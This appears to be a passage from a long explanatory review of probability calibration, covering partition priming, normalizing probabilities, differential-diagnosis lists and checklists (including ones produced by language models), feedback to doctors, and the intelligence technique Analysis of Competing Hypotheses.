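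The original samples were small. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated most of the studies with 603 Americans. They found the effect again, though weaker, in the questions about the hottest day, a sports league, the weekday and the job applicant. They found no consistent support for it in a question about share prices, or in a choice between a sure payment and a bet on a share price. In the original 2003 study, 23% of people took the bet with the yes-or-no wording and 11% with the other wording. The effect on stated probabilities is therefore fairly well established, but the evidence that it changes decisions is weak.

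Listing events explicitly affects probabilities in the same way as wording does. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, studied the usual procedure, in which an analyst lists a set of events and an expert gives a probability for each. The probabilities were biased toward an equal split among whichever events the analyst listed. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start from equal probabilities and then adjust.

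The Stanford doctors' averages look somewhat like this. The table's figures for ectopic pregnancy are 100% minus the other two figures.

| Diagnosis | Short list | Equal shares of three | Long list | Equal shares of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gastroenteritis | 31% | 33% | 16% | 17% |
| Ectopic pregnancy | about 19% | 33% | about 15% | 17% |
| Everything else | 50% | 33% | 69% | 67% |

The averages for the long list are within about two points of an equal split. Individual doctors may still have divided the probability unequally, since very different answers can average out to the same figures. With the short list, the doctors clearly didn't just split the total equally among the three possibilities.

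A simple model shows what the pull could do to calibration. Suppose people give a weight of 0.3 to the equal share and 0.7 to their initial belief, where n is the number of entries:

judgment = 0.3 × (1/n) + 0.7 × initial belief

The 0.3 is invented, and it would presumably be lower for someone who knows the subject well. The table starts from a belief of 0.90 in the leading hypothesis. The last two columns show the judgment minus the true rate of being right, so a positive number means overconfidence.

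| Entries on the list | Judgment | If right 70% of the time | If right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 0.90 | +0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.78 | +0.08 | −0.12 |
| 5 | 0.69 | −0.01 | −0.21 |
| 10 | 0.66 | −0.04 | −0.24 |

For people who are right 70% of the time, listing five possibilities almost eliminates their overconfidence, and listing ten makes them slightly underconfident. People who were already well calibrated become underconfident with a list of any length, and more so with longer lists.

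In this model, lists of equal length don't affect discrimination. If every list has five entries, all the leading hypotheses move according to the same formula and keep their order, so AUROC doesn't change. If the lists have different lengths, that difference alone can change the order. A belief of 0.90 with ten entries becomes 0.66, while a belief of 0.80 with two entries becomes 0.71, so an overseer who checked the least confident answers first would start with the wrong one. Unlikely possibilities also gain probability. If the leading hypothesis on a five-entry list has 90% and its four rivals share the rest equally, each rival goes from 2.5% to 7.75%, which could be enough to make a reader spend time on it.

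### Making the numbers add up

When people judge hypotheses separately, as the physicians in Tel Aviv did, the probabilities often sum to more than 1. For example, four hypotheses, only one of which can be right, might be given probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which sum to 1.2. Normalization means adjusting the probabilities of competing hypotheses so that they sum to no more than 1.

One method finds the set of probabilities that sums to 1 and is closest to the original. Collins, Mandel and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, measure closeness by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The smallest total change comes from sharing the excess equally. The excess here is 0.2, so each of the four answers loses 0.05, giving 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25. (If this would make an answer negative, it gets zero and the others absorb the rest.)

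The other common method divides each number by the total, here 1.2, which gives about 0.17, 0.25, 0.33 and 0.25. Larger numbers fall by more than smaller ones, and the ratios between them stay the same.

Neither method changes the ranking here, so the third answer is still first and the second and fourth are still tied. Normalization therefore can't correct someone who favors the wrong answer. It can only improve the probabilities, and the two methods differ in how reliably they do that. The table gives the total squared error over the four answers, which is four times the Brier score.

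| Right answer | As stated | Closest set | Divided by 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (0.2) | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Second or fourth (0.3) | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Third (0.4) | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| None of them | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The closest set improves the score by 0.01 whichever of the four answers is right. Collins and colleagues cite a proof that this kind of adjustment always improves accuracy when the constraints involve only addition and subtraction. Division isn't guaranteed to improve accuracy. It improves the score more than the closest set does when a weaker answer is right, but worsens the score when the leading hypothesis is right.

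Dividing each probability by their total has an advantage over the pull toward equal shares, because the change in the leading hypothesis's probability depends on how strong its rivals are. McKenzie (1997), in *Underweighting Alternatives and Overconfidence*, used this division as the standard for judging between two hypotheses. If a person considers each hypothesis separately and gives both 0.8, each becomes 0.5. If the person gives them 0.7 and 0.2, the first rises to 0.78.

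McKenzie simulated 9,801 pairs of separate judgments. When the simulated judge ignored the second hypothesis, average confidence was 74.7% and expected accuracy was 63.0%. When the judge took full account of it, both were 69.0%. They match because the simulation uses the normalized number as the true probability. The simulation still shows that ignoring the second hypothesis produces overconfidence even when each separate judgment is well calibrated, and that it makes people choose the wrong hypothesis more often.

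McKenzie's reanalysis of an experiment with simulated medical diagnoses provides some evidence from real people. One group tended to neglect the alternative diagnosis, and encouraging them to consider it reduced their overconfidence from 20.9 points to 13.8. Their confidence fell by 4.0 points and their expected accuracy rose by 3.1, although the rise in accuracy was not significant on its own. A second group, which already took the alternative into account, showed no significant change. This difference between the groups is closer to a selective correction than to a general drop in confidence, but the reanalysis doesn't show whether confidence fell most on the wrong answers.

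### When the right answer is not on the list

Both methods of normalization assume that one of the listed answers is right, but in the last row of the table all four are wrong. Normalizing still improves the scores there because it lowers all four probabilities. However, they now add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for the correct answer, so a reader might reasonably conclude that the correct answer is on the list.

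Normalizing upward is worse. Suppose a doctor gives four diagnoses probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, reserving 0.4 for conditions that aren't on the list. Software that requires a total of 1 would change these to 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 by the first method. If the patient has something else, the total squared error rises from 0.10 to 0.26, or to 0.28 if the software instead divides each original probability by 0.6. It is safer to reduce totals above 1 and leave lower totals unchanged, unless the list is known to be complete.

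The probabilities on a list should add up to the chance that the list contains the correct answer. If a doctor's lists contain the correct diagnosis 90% of the time, the listed probabilities should add up to 0.9 on average, and a normalized 0.35 should be closer to 0.32. The doctor can add a "none of these" entry before normalizing, but people give that entry too little probability when they haven't thought of what belongs in it, as happened with the fault trees, and normalizing doesn't correct this. The same problem arises when researchers normalize a language model's confidence over several candidate answers and none is correct.

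### Whether coherent probabilities are more accurate

Probabilities that obey the rules of probability theory are called coherent. Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a doctor who gives a strain a 99% probability and everything else 1% is coherent but may be badly wrong. However, for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is more accurate whatever happens. That makes coherence worth having, but it doesn't show that the more coherent of two people knows more.

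Early studies found little connection between the coherence of people's probability judgments and their accuracy. In *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022) describe one study in which expert doctors were more accurate but no more coherent, and another in which the correlation between coherence and accuracy among professional economists was close to zero. They ran a larger test with 45 people who had never played poker, 37 occasional players and 186 experts. Participants estimated how often various three-card combinations would come up in 1,000 deals. Each set of three questions covered every possibility, so the estimates in each set should have added up to 1,000.

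The researchers compared each person's coherence on one set of questions with their accuracy on another, because accurate estimates are automatically coherent and using the same questions would have guaranteed a correlation. They made 30 of these comparisons for each group. The correlation was significantly positive in 25 for the novices, 16 for the occasional players and 27 for the experts, and was never significantly negative. Differences in recent poker experience explained almost none of the correlation.

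Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that people estimate a probability by thinking of a sample of cases, and that larger samples make their answers more accurate and more coherent. If so, coherence is partly a sign of careful thought, and forcing someone's numbers to add up wouldn't make them think more carefully. Card combinations are also an easy case because every possibility is known in advance, but someone diagnosing a patient can assign coherent probabilities to a list that omits the patient's disease.

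Normalizing has nevertheless improved accuracy in practice, including in an experiment with British intelligence analysts. Coherence can also be used to give more weight to the more coherent people when averaging a group's answers. Collins and colleagues reanalyzed six experiments on general knowledge and statistical reasoning and found that this weighting often improved accuracy but sometimes reduced it, especially when the weighting was extreme. Coherence on one task was also of limited use for predicting accuracy on another.

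The weighting worked less well when the question format made it trivial to give coherent answers. A form that rejects any total other than 100% does this to some extent. It guarantees that the numbers add up, but it hides whether a person's separate judgments were already consistent or the person adjusted the last number until the form accepted the total.

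## Doctors who write or receive a list of possible diagnoses

Medical students learn to write a differential diagnosis partly to avoid premature closure. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, describe this as the tendency to stop looking for the correct diagnosis after finding an adequate one. For example, a doctor might blame a swollen calf on a muscle strain and never check for a clot. Overconfidence probably makes premature closure more likely, as Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019) argue in *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, because a doctor who feels sure has little reason to look again.

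Doctors' correct diagnoses tend to be quicker than their wrong ones, even though doctors are often told to slow down. Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, timed 117 hospital residents on eight written cases. The residents took an average of 115 seconds when they were right and 129 when they were wrong. This makes speed a poor warning sign of error, but it doesn't prove that haste is harmless, because hard cases probably take longer and also cause more errors.

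Confidence was a somewhat better sign of whether a diagnosis was right. The residents were about 12 points more confident in their right diagnoses than in their wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart without any list. But they made little use of this ability when deciding whether to look something up. They wanted to do so in 59% of the cases they got right and 68% of the cases they got wrong, a difference that could be due to chance.

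### Lists that doctors write themselves

Lambe and colleagues gave four written cases to 186 medical students in Ireland. A control group wrote down the first diagnosis that came to mind. The other students went through guided reflection. They wrote a first diagnosis, noted the case details for and against it, listed alternatives, and did the same for each. Then they ranked all the diagnoses and chose a final one. One group had to list two alternatives and another six.

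| Group | First diagnosis right | Final diagnosis right | Right diagnosis on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 47% | 47% | n/a |
| Two alternatives | 49% | 42% | 70% |
| Six alternatives | 45% | 41% | 72% |

The lists contained the right diagnosis much more often than the first guesses did, as one would expect when people can name several diagnoses instead of one. But the students couldn't tell which diagnosis on the list was right, so final accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups.

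Students who wrote lists kept their first diagnosis in 83% of cases. When they changed it, they corrected 30 wrong diagnoses and abandoned 40 right ones. The difference could be chance, but a method isn't useful for catching errors if it leads students to abandon about as many right diagnoses as they correct wrong ones.

Writing alternatives hardly changed the students' confidence either, with averages moving by about a tenth of a point from a start of around three. Lambe and colleagues had wondered whether asking for six alternatives would make students more confident, much as asking for ten had increased hindsight bias. They found no sign of this, but the students asked for six listed only three on average, so most of them may have stopped when it got hard.

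Several earlier trials had found that guided reflection improves accuracy, mainly on complex cases. Costa Filho and colleagues also got a better result with a similar procedure called deliberate reflection. They showed 12 photographs of skin conditions to 61 final-year students in Brazil and gave them 30 seconds to diagnose each one and rate their confidence. Then 33 students spent three and a half minutes on each photograph, listing the visual features for and against their diagnosis. They also had to assume the diagnosis was wrong, name two alternatives, and list the features for and against those. The other 28 spent the time on a word puzzle. Everyone then gave a final diagnosis and a new confidence rating.

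The students who reflected got 49.7% of their final diagnoses right, compared with 38.4% for those who did the puzzle. More than five points of that 11-point gap existed before anyone had reflected (46.0% against 40.5%). Accuracy rose by 3.8 points in the reflection group, or about one more correct photograph for every two students, and fell by 2.1 points in the puzzle group. The difference between the two changes was significant. The initial gap may have arisen because the researchers assigned whole hospital rotations to alternating groups instead of randomizing individual students.

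Costa Filho and colleagues measured calibration with the over-under index, which is average confidence minus accuracy on a scale from −1 to 1, so a positive number means overconfidence. The index was 0.15 for students who reflected and 0.20 for those who didn't, which was not a significant difference. They had expected a larger difference because writing down reasons against an answer had improved calibration for Koriat and colleagues' volunteers. But the students who reflected were slightly more confident than the others (64.3% against 58.9%, also not significant), so any improvement in calibration came entirely from higher accuracy.

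The results look different when the photographs are split into the six that students found easiest and the six they found hardest.

| Photographs | Group | Accuracy | Confidence | Over-under index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest six | Puzzle | 60.1% | 65.9% | 0.06 |
| Easiest six | Reflection | 76.8% | 69.2% | −0.08 |
| Hardest six | Puzzle | 16.7% | 51.8% | 0.35 |
| Hardest six | Reflection | 22.7% | 59.3% | 0.37 |

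On the easy photographs, reflection turned slight overconfidence into slight underconfidence. It apparently made no difference on the hard ones, where the students were very overconfident and a remedy ought to help. This makes sense if reflection depends on knowledge, because a student who doesn't know what pemphigus looks like is unlikely to list it or to notice that a photograph of it doesn't fit eczema very well. The researchers divided the photographs into easy and hard afterwards, using the students' own scores, which exaggerates the contrast between the two groups.

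### Checklists from someone else

If the trouble is that students don't know enough to write a good list, giving them one should help. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized experiment that tested this. Ninety medical students in Berlin diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath, choosing from 30 tests for each. One group gave only a final diagnosis. A second group got a general prompt to write down every diagnosis they considered and then rank them. The rest got the same prompt and a checklist of 17 possible diagnoses. Each student's checklist included the right diagnosis for three of the patients and omitted it for the other three. The researchers warned these students that the checklist might be incomplete.

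| | No list | Prompt only | Checklist with the right diagnosis | Checklist without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis right | 49% | 53% | 75% | 43% |
| Right diagnosis on the student's own list | n/a | 69% | 89% | 66% |
| Confidence, from 10 to 100 | 59 | 65 | 73 | 68 |
| Minutes per patient | 2:59 | 3:28 | 3:52 | 4:20 |

The prompt did not significantly improve accuracy. Students who received it wrote down an average of 3.7 diagnoses, about as many as people considered in earlier studies without a prompt, so they may have considered several diagnoses anyway. The checklist greatly improved accuracy when it contained the right diagnosis. When it didn't, accuracy was six points lower than with no list, though this could be chance. Students also spent 53 to 81 more seconds per patient with a checklist, and they spent the most time on patients whose diagnosis was missing from it. They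 didn't order more tests, so the extra time went on thinking or reading.

A real checklist will sometimes omit the right diagnosis, so its value depends on how often that happens. If the percentages in the table held generally, a checklist would need to contain the right diagnosis for only one patient in five to match the accuracy of having no list (0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 43%, or about 49%), which is an easy standard to meet.

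Calibration is harder to protect than accuracy. After adjusting for the difficulty of the case, the checklist raised confidence by about 10 points whether or not it included the right diagnosis. If the confidence ratings are treated as percentages, students were 73% confident and 75% right when the checklist included the right diagnosis, 68% confident and 43% right when it didn't, and 59% confident and 49% right without a checklist. By the same arithmetic, a checklist would need to include the right diagnosis for about 55% of patients to avoid increasing overconfidence. That figure is rough because students rated their confidence on a scale from least to most confident, rather than giving a probability. But there is clearly a range below that threshold where a checklist includes the right diagnosis often enough to make doctors more accurate but still makes them more overconfident.

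Kämmer and colleagues also measured discrimination, by subtracting each student's average confidence in wrong diagnoses from their average confidence in right ones. The gap was 10.6 points with no list, 17.0 with the prompt, 3.2 with a complete checklist and 10.2 with an incomplete one. None of the differences was significant, and with only six patients per student the measure was very noisy. If the larger gap with the prompt proved real, it would be a good argument for making people write their own lists.

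A colleague's suggested diagnosis can shorten the list of diagnoses a doctor writes. In *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question* (2022), Staal, Speelman and colleagues gave medical interns six letters from family doctors referring patients to the emergency department. Two letters suggested the right diagnosis, two suggested a plausible wrong one, and two gave only the main complaint. Interns listed an average of 1.85 possible diagnoses without a suggestion, 1.52 after a right suggestion and 1.42 after a wrong one.

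The suggestions had no significant effect on accuracy, confidence or time. Interns were right 46% of the time with no suggestion, 57% with a right one and 51% with a wrong one. With only 39 interns in the analysis, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 11 points, so it is weak evidence that wrong suggestions are harmless. To avoid prompting reflection, the researchers collected the lists after the interns had diagnosed all six patients, so some interns may have reconstructed what they had been thinking. The study does suggest that naming one diagnosis makes people consider fewer others, without any change in confidence that might alert them to it.

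### Lists from language models

A language model can write a checklist for a particular patient, whereas a printed one is the same for every patient with the same complaint. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) tested this with AMIE, a Google model built for diagnostic reasoning, using 302 difficult cases from a medical journal and 20 clinicians. Two clinicians read each case, and each wrote a list of possible diagnoses without help. One could then revise their list using search engines and other standard references, and the other could use those and AMIE.

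| | Right diagnosis on the list | Right diagnosis at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, no help | 33.6% | 15.9% |
| Clinicians with search | 44.5% | 24.3% |
| Clinicians with AMIE | 51.8% | 25.2% |
| AMIE alone | 59.1% | 29.2% |

Compared with search, AMIE improved the coverage of the clinicians' lists by seven points but the accuracy of their leading hypothesis by only one. Some of the extra coverage may have come from length, because the lists had a median of eight diagnoses with AMIE and seven with search. Clinicians using AMIE also did worse on both measures than AMIE alone, so they must have discarded some of its right answers. Like the Irish students, they had trouble choosing from the list. A patient would benefit from the better coverage only if the doctor tested for something lower on the list, and the clinicians in this study could not order tests.

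McDuff and colleagues studied the quality of the lists, not the clinicians' confidence. Two trials from 2026 also measured confidence, and both found a problem with it.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, built RaDaR, a model that suggests five diagnoses for patients who may have a rare disease. They randomly assigned physicians from 28 hospitals to use either the internet alone or the internet and RaDaR, and 76 completed the trial, diagnosing five cases each. Physicians with RaDaR were more accurate (49.4% against 28.0%) and took no more time. But their calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, was also higher (0.48 against 0.39). When they got a diagnosis wrong, they had high or very high confidence in it 65.9% of the time, compared with 27.1% for physicians without RaDaR.

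Out of every 100 cases, RaDaR reduced wrong diagnoses from 72 to about 51, but it increased wrong diagnoses that the physician felt sure of from about 20 to 33. Confidence in right diagnoses was similarly high in both groups, so confidence was less useful for telling right from wrong with RaDaR. A hospital that double-checked only the cases its doctors were unsure about would miss more errors with RaDaR than without it, even though its doctors would make fewer. Chen and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, and the trial can't show whether the list itself made physicians confident or whether any advice from an AI system would have done the same.

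*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller trial with 68 medical students and three cases. Half of the students could use only websites and books. The other half first diagnosed each case in the same way and then used ChatGPT-4o, which gave them five possible diagnoses, each with an estimated likelihood and a short explanation. With ChatGPT, 77.5% of the students' leading diagnoses were right, compared with 32.4% in the control group.

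The students who used ChatGPT went from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. Their over-under index was 0.06 before they saw any AI advice and −0.07 afterward, while their average confidence rose from 5.2 to 7.0 out of 10. The control group's index was 0.28, but most of the difference between the groups had nothing to do with the list, because the ChatGPT group was already well calibrated before seeing it.

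The change in discrimination is more worrying. In the control group, the students' more confident diagnoses were more often right (regression coefficient 0.87). The same was true of the other group before it used ChatGPT (0.46), but afterwards its confidence had no detectable connection with being right (0.03). A coefficient from 34 students and three cases is imprecise, particularly when most of the answers are correct. But the result resembles the worked example in which all 100 answers were relabelled as 70%.

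One of the three cases shows how this can happen. The patient was a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis, and 73.5% of the students in the ChatGPT group recognized it before they used the model. ChatGPT usually listed juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a childhood disease, first. Only one student in the group had chosen that diagnosis beforehand, but 38.2% chose it afterwards, and the share who were right fell to 52.9%. Two students asked ChatGPT for the age limit for the juvenile disease and kept their original diagnosis. Their question was a quick way to test the top diagnosis, and the likelihood estimates did not provide such a test.

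The two trials disagree about average calibration, possibly because receiving a list seems to make doctors and students more confident, whether or not the added confidence is justified. The Berlin students also became more confident with their checklist. If the list is usually right, as ChatGPT's was on two of these three cases, the extra confidence is about what it should be. It was too high with rare diseases, where physicians using RaDaR were still wrong half the time. In these trials, a supplied list seemed more likely to raise confidence indiscriminately than to lower it.

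### A list compared with other kinds of advice

None of this shows whether five diagnoses are better than one. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 patients from scans and short descriptions, and randomly assigned each radiologist to receive either no advice or one of three kinds from GPT-4: a single diagnosis, a list of five diagnoses in order of likelihood with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

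| Advice from GPT-4 | GPT-4's first answer right | Change in radiologists' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points |
| Five diagnoses | 65% | +2.5 points |
| One diagnosis with reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points |

Only the step-by-step reasoning produced a significant improvement. The radiologists with a list also followed wrong advice the most. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, they gave it as their own answer 63% of the time if the explanation was sound and 80% if it wasn't. Radiologists shown a single wrong diagnosis repeated it 25% and 31% of the time, and those shown one with step-by-step reasoning did so 30% of the time. A list is meant to reduce such errors, and in three of the seven cases where GPT-4's first answer was wrong, the right one was further down the list.

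Part of the problem was that GPT-4's first answer was worse when it had to write a list. Spitzer and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the patients for whom all three kinds of advice were right or all were wrong. This removed the unfairness but excluded the patients for whom the kind of advice mattered most. Accuracy was then 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with the reasoning. The study gives no sign that seeing four alternatives protected radiologists from a bad first answer, though it doesn't establish that lists make them gullible.

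*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* suggests, by contrast, that explanations add little to a list of diagnoses. In the study, 28 physicians diagnosed five cases in three successive attempts. Their scores improved significantly on the second attempt but not between the second and the third, and the researchers concluded that most of the benefit came from the model's candidate diagnoses themselves. Less experienced physicians did worse than blood specialists on the first attempt, but not once they had the model's help. A list of names may be enough for physicians who hadn't thought of the right disease but would recognize it. The radiologists may instead have already known the candidates and needed a reason to choose between them.

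Supporting evidence can also mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians received single answers from a language model, along with the medical sources it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but gave up 23 right ones. That is a much better ratio than the Irish students' 30 corrected to 40 given up, though the students had only their own ideas to go on.

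The physicians also judged whether each source supported the model's answer. They used this evidence well when they had been wrong and the model was right, switching to its answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it and 34% of the time if they didn't. But when they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases without apparent support for the model's answer and in only 8 of 23 cases with it. The numbers are small, but overreliance was clearly worst when a source seemed to support a wrong answer. A well-written justification beside each item on a list could have the same effect.

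### Feedback instead of a list

Telling doctors which of their diagnoses were wrong might be a more direct way to calibrate them, since most rarely find out. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (Staal, Katarya and colleagues, 2023), interns diagnosed 20 chest X-rays by choosing from five options. One group got no feedback, another learned whether each answer was right, and a third was shown the correct diagnosis and how to recognize it. All three groups then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback, and 116 interns finished the study.

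| Earlier feedback | Accuracy | Confidence, out of 10 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 5.7 | 0.05 |
| Right or wrong | 65% | 6.4 | 0.12 |
| Correct diagnosis with explanation | 68% | 6.4 | 0.19 |

The researchers measured calibration with R². They plotted each intern's average confidence against the intern's accuracy and calculated how much of the variation in one matched variation in the other, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). R² was 0.03 for the hospital residents who had diagnosed written cases under time pressure. Feedback therefore seems to have helped, but even the highest R² is low.

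R² also doesn't measure calibration in the usual sense. If every intern were overconfident by exactly 30 points, the R² would still be 1. Because it compares interns with one another, it can't show whether an intern was more confident on the X-rays they got right. The averages in the table are easier to interpret. Interns without feedback were overconfident by about eight points, while those who had received either kind of feedback were underconfident by one to four.

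Staal and colleagues caution that they can't tell whether feedback made the interns better judges of their own ability or just better at reading X-rays. The second explanation fits the averages well. Accuracy rose by 16 to 19 points and confidence by only about six, so the interns' accuracy mostly rose to match the confidence they already had. Deliberate reflection had worked the same way on the skin photographs, but it raised accuracy much less.

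It's hard to say which method is better, because none of these trials compared feedback with a list and they used different measures of calibration. Feedback has a practical advantage because a doctor can learn from it once and apply it to later patients, whereas a list takes time for every patient. But the interns took their test immediately after the training, so the study doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. Feedback also failed on hard cases, as reflection had. R² was between 0.01 and 0.02 in all three groups on the difficult X-rays, although the test included only two difficult X-rays.

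## Intelligence analysts who score evidence against every hypothesis

Most of the Irish medical students' lists contained the right diagnosis, but the students often failed to pick it. Intelligence analysts have a technique meant to help with choosing from a list of hypotheses, called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). They rate each piece of evidence against every hypothesis in a matrix, then use the ratings to rank the hypotheses.

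### Where ACH came from

The technique's inventor, Richards Heuer, spent 24 years in CIA operations and worked as a consultant after retiring in 1979, according to the CIA's *Remembering Richards J Heuer*. His *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) presented ACH as a remedy for analysts' common habit of picking the answer that seems most likely, checking whether the evidence supports it, and stopping if it does. Analysts who do this can easily miss that most of the same evidence also fits other explanations.

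The book's chapter on the technique, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (ACH), discusses India's nuclear tests in 1998. US intelligence had reported no sign that India would test soon. Heuer argues that ACH would have made analysts consider whether India was hiding its preparations. They would then have given little weight to the lack of evidence, because a country that hides its preparations well leaves few signs of them. This is plausible, but Heuer knew the outcome when he wrote, and nobody can check what analysts using ACH would have concluded.

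Structured techniques like ACH were mostly optional until the September 11 attacks in 2001 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003, which exposed serious intelligence failures. Part of the case for the invasion rested on fabricated claims by an informant code-named Curveball. A 2004 US law required agencies to use such techniques, and Britain and other Western countries made similar reforms. A 2009 US government handbook said that ACH "has proved to be a highly effective technique" for large amounts of data, but cited no evidence.

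### The eight steps

Heuer's procedure goes as follows:

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who have different perspectives. More than seven may be unmanageable.
2. List the evidence for and against each one, including assumptions and anything that should have happened but didn't.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. Work along each row, rating how consistent that evidence is with each hypothesis.
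4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart, and reconsider the wording of the hypotheses.
5. Rank the hypotheses by trying to disprove them. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the likeliest.
6. Check whether the ranking depends on a few items that could be wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the ones that came lower down.
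8. Name future events that would suggest the conclusion is wrong.

The third step differs most from what analysts do naturally. Heuer compares it to a doctor considering a patient's high temperature, which is good evidence of illness but poor evidence of which illness. A doctor thinking only about flu may count the fever in its favor, while one who works along the row will see that the fever fits every illness on the list. If this step works, it should help people choose between the answers on a list, which a general drop in confidence cannot do.

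Heuer also expected ACH to lower confidence. Analysts who use it often give the alternatives more probability than they otherwise would, and "one becomes less confident of what one thought one knew." Heuer thought this might reflect how uncertain the situation really was. Lower confidence would improve the calibration of overconfident analysts, but it would worsen the calibration of intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts, which Mandel and Barnes (2014) found to be underconfident.

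### What the scoring leaves out

In the usual form of ACH, ratings run from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), and only the negative ratings count toward the score. Suppose five pieces of evidence have ratings of {2, 2, 2, 2, −2} for hypothesis A and {0, 0, 1, 0, −1} for hypothesis B. A scores −2 and B scores −1, so B ranks higher, even though four of the five pieces of evidence fit A better.

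The table shows why this can be a mistake. Each rating in it stands for an invented chance of seeing that piece of evidence if the hypothesis is true.

| Evidence | Rating for A | Chance if A is true | Rating for B | Chance if B is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 90% | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 90% | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 90% | 1 | 70% |
| 4 | 2 | 90% | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | −2 | 10% | −1 | 30% |
| All five together | | 6.6% | | 2.6% |

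If the five items are independent, multiplying their chances shows that seeing all of them is 2.5 times as likely under A as under B. An analyst who started out thinking A and B equally likely should now give A a probability of 71%, but ACH ranks B first.

Heuer discounts supportive evidence because it often fits the rival hypotheses as well, but here the evidence in the first row favors A. The third step is meant to reveal this by working along the row. The scoring in the fifth step then ignores it because neither rating is negative.

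Critics think the rule misapplies Karl Popper's ideas about falsification. A single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white. But one report can rarely disprove a claim about a particular case, such as the claim that Iran is developing a nuclear weapon, so an analyst has to weigh the evidence on both sides.

The scoring also leaves out base rates, which are how common each possibility was before the evidence. If B had been five times as common as A beforehand, B would end up about twice as likely as A, and ACH's ranking would be right. But the scores would still be −2 and −1, because the matrix doesn't include base rates.

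Small differences in how people use the scale can reverse the ranking too. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count mildly against A and that three items count more strongly against B. All three analysts give A five ratings of −1, for a total of −5. The first gives B three ratings of −2, for a total of −6, and so ranks A first. The second gives B two ratings of −2 and one of −1, for a total of −5, so A and B tie. The third saves −2 for extreme cases and gives B three ratings of −1, for a total of −3, and so ranks B first.

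Heuer's original version is less rigid than this. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls the count of minuses only a rough ranking, because some evidence matters more, and tells the analyst, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." It also suggests that analysts can put probabilities in the cells, as in the table above. The usual ACH software adjusts the ratings for the quality and relevance of the evidence but still gives supportive evidence a score of zero.

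### A trial with 50 analysts

A trial at a British intelligence organization tested ACH on 50 working analysts, who had an average of 14 months' experience. A randomly chosen half took a half-day course in ACH and then used all eight steps on a task. The other half did the task however they liked and took the course afterwards. A 2018 paper analyzed the probabilities the analysts gave, and *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined their written work.

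The analysts judged which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the local population. The analysts also had 12 clues about the man, such as his age, language and clothing, and knew what percentage of each tribe matched each clue. He had taken a truth serum, so they could trust his answers.

Assuming the clues were independent, combining them with the population shares by Bayes' theorem gives probabilities of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%. The error in the table is the average gap between these probabilities and an analyst's own, on a scale from 0 to 1.

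| | With ACH | Without ACH | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total probability given to the four tribes | 177% | 154% | No |
| Average error | 0.26 | 0.21 | No |
| Correlation with the correct ranking of tribes | 0.29 | 0.24 | No |
| Chose the likeliest tribe | 36% | 33% | No |
| Used the population shares | 12% | 52% | Yes |
| Correlation between ratings of the clues' usefulness and their real value | 0.68 | 0.17 | Yes |

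ACH did not make the analysts more accurate, and they may have done slightly worse with it. Both groups did only slightly better than random numbers, which would have had an average error of 0.33.

The man could belong to only one tribe, so the four probabilities should have totaled 100%, an average of 25% each. Analysts using ACH gave each tribe an average of 44%, for a total of about 176%. When the researchers asked only whether he came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, the totals were 95% with ACH and 98% without it, close to the 100% that support theory predicts for a question with two possible answers. Heuer had expected ACH to shift probability from the leading hypothesis to its rivals, but these totals don't show whether the leading hypothesis lost any.

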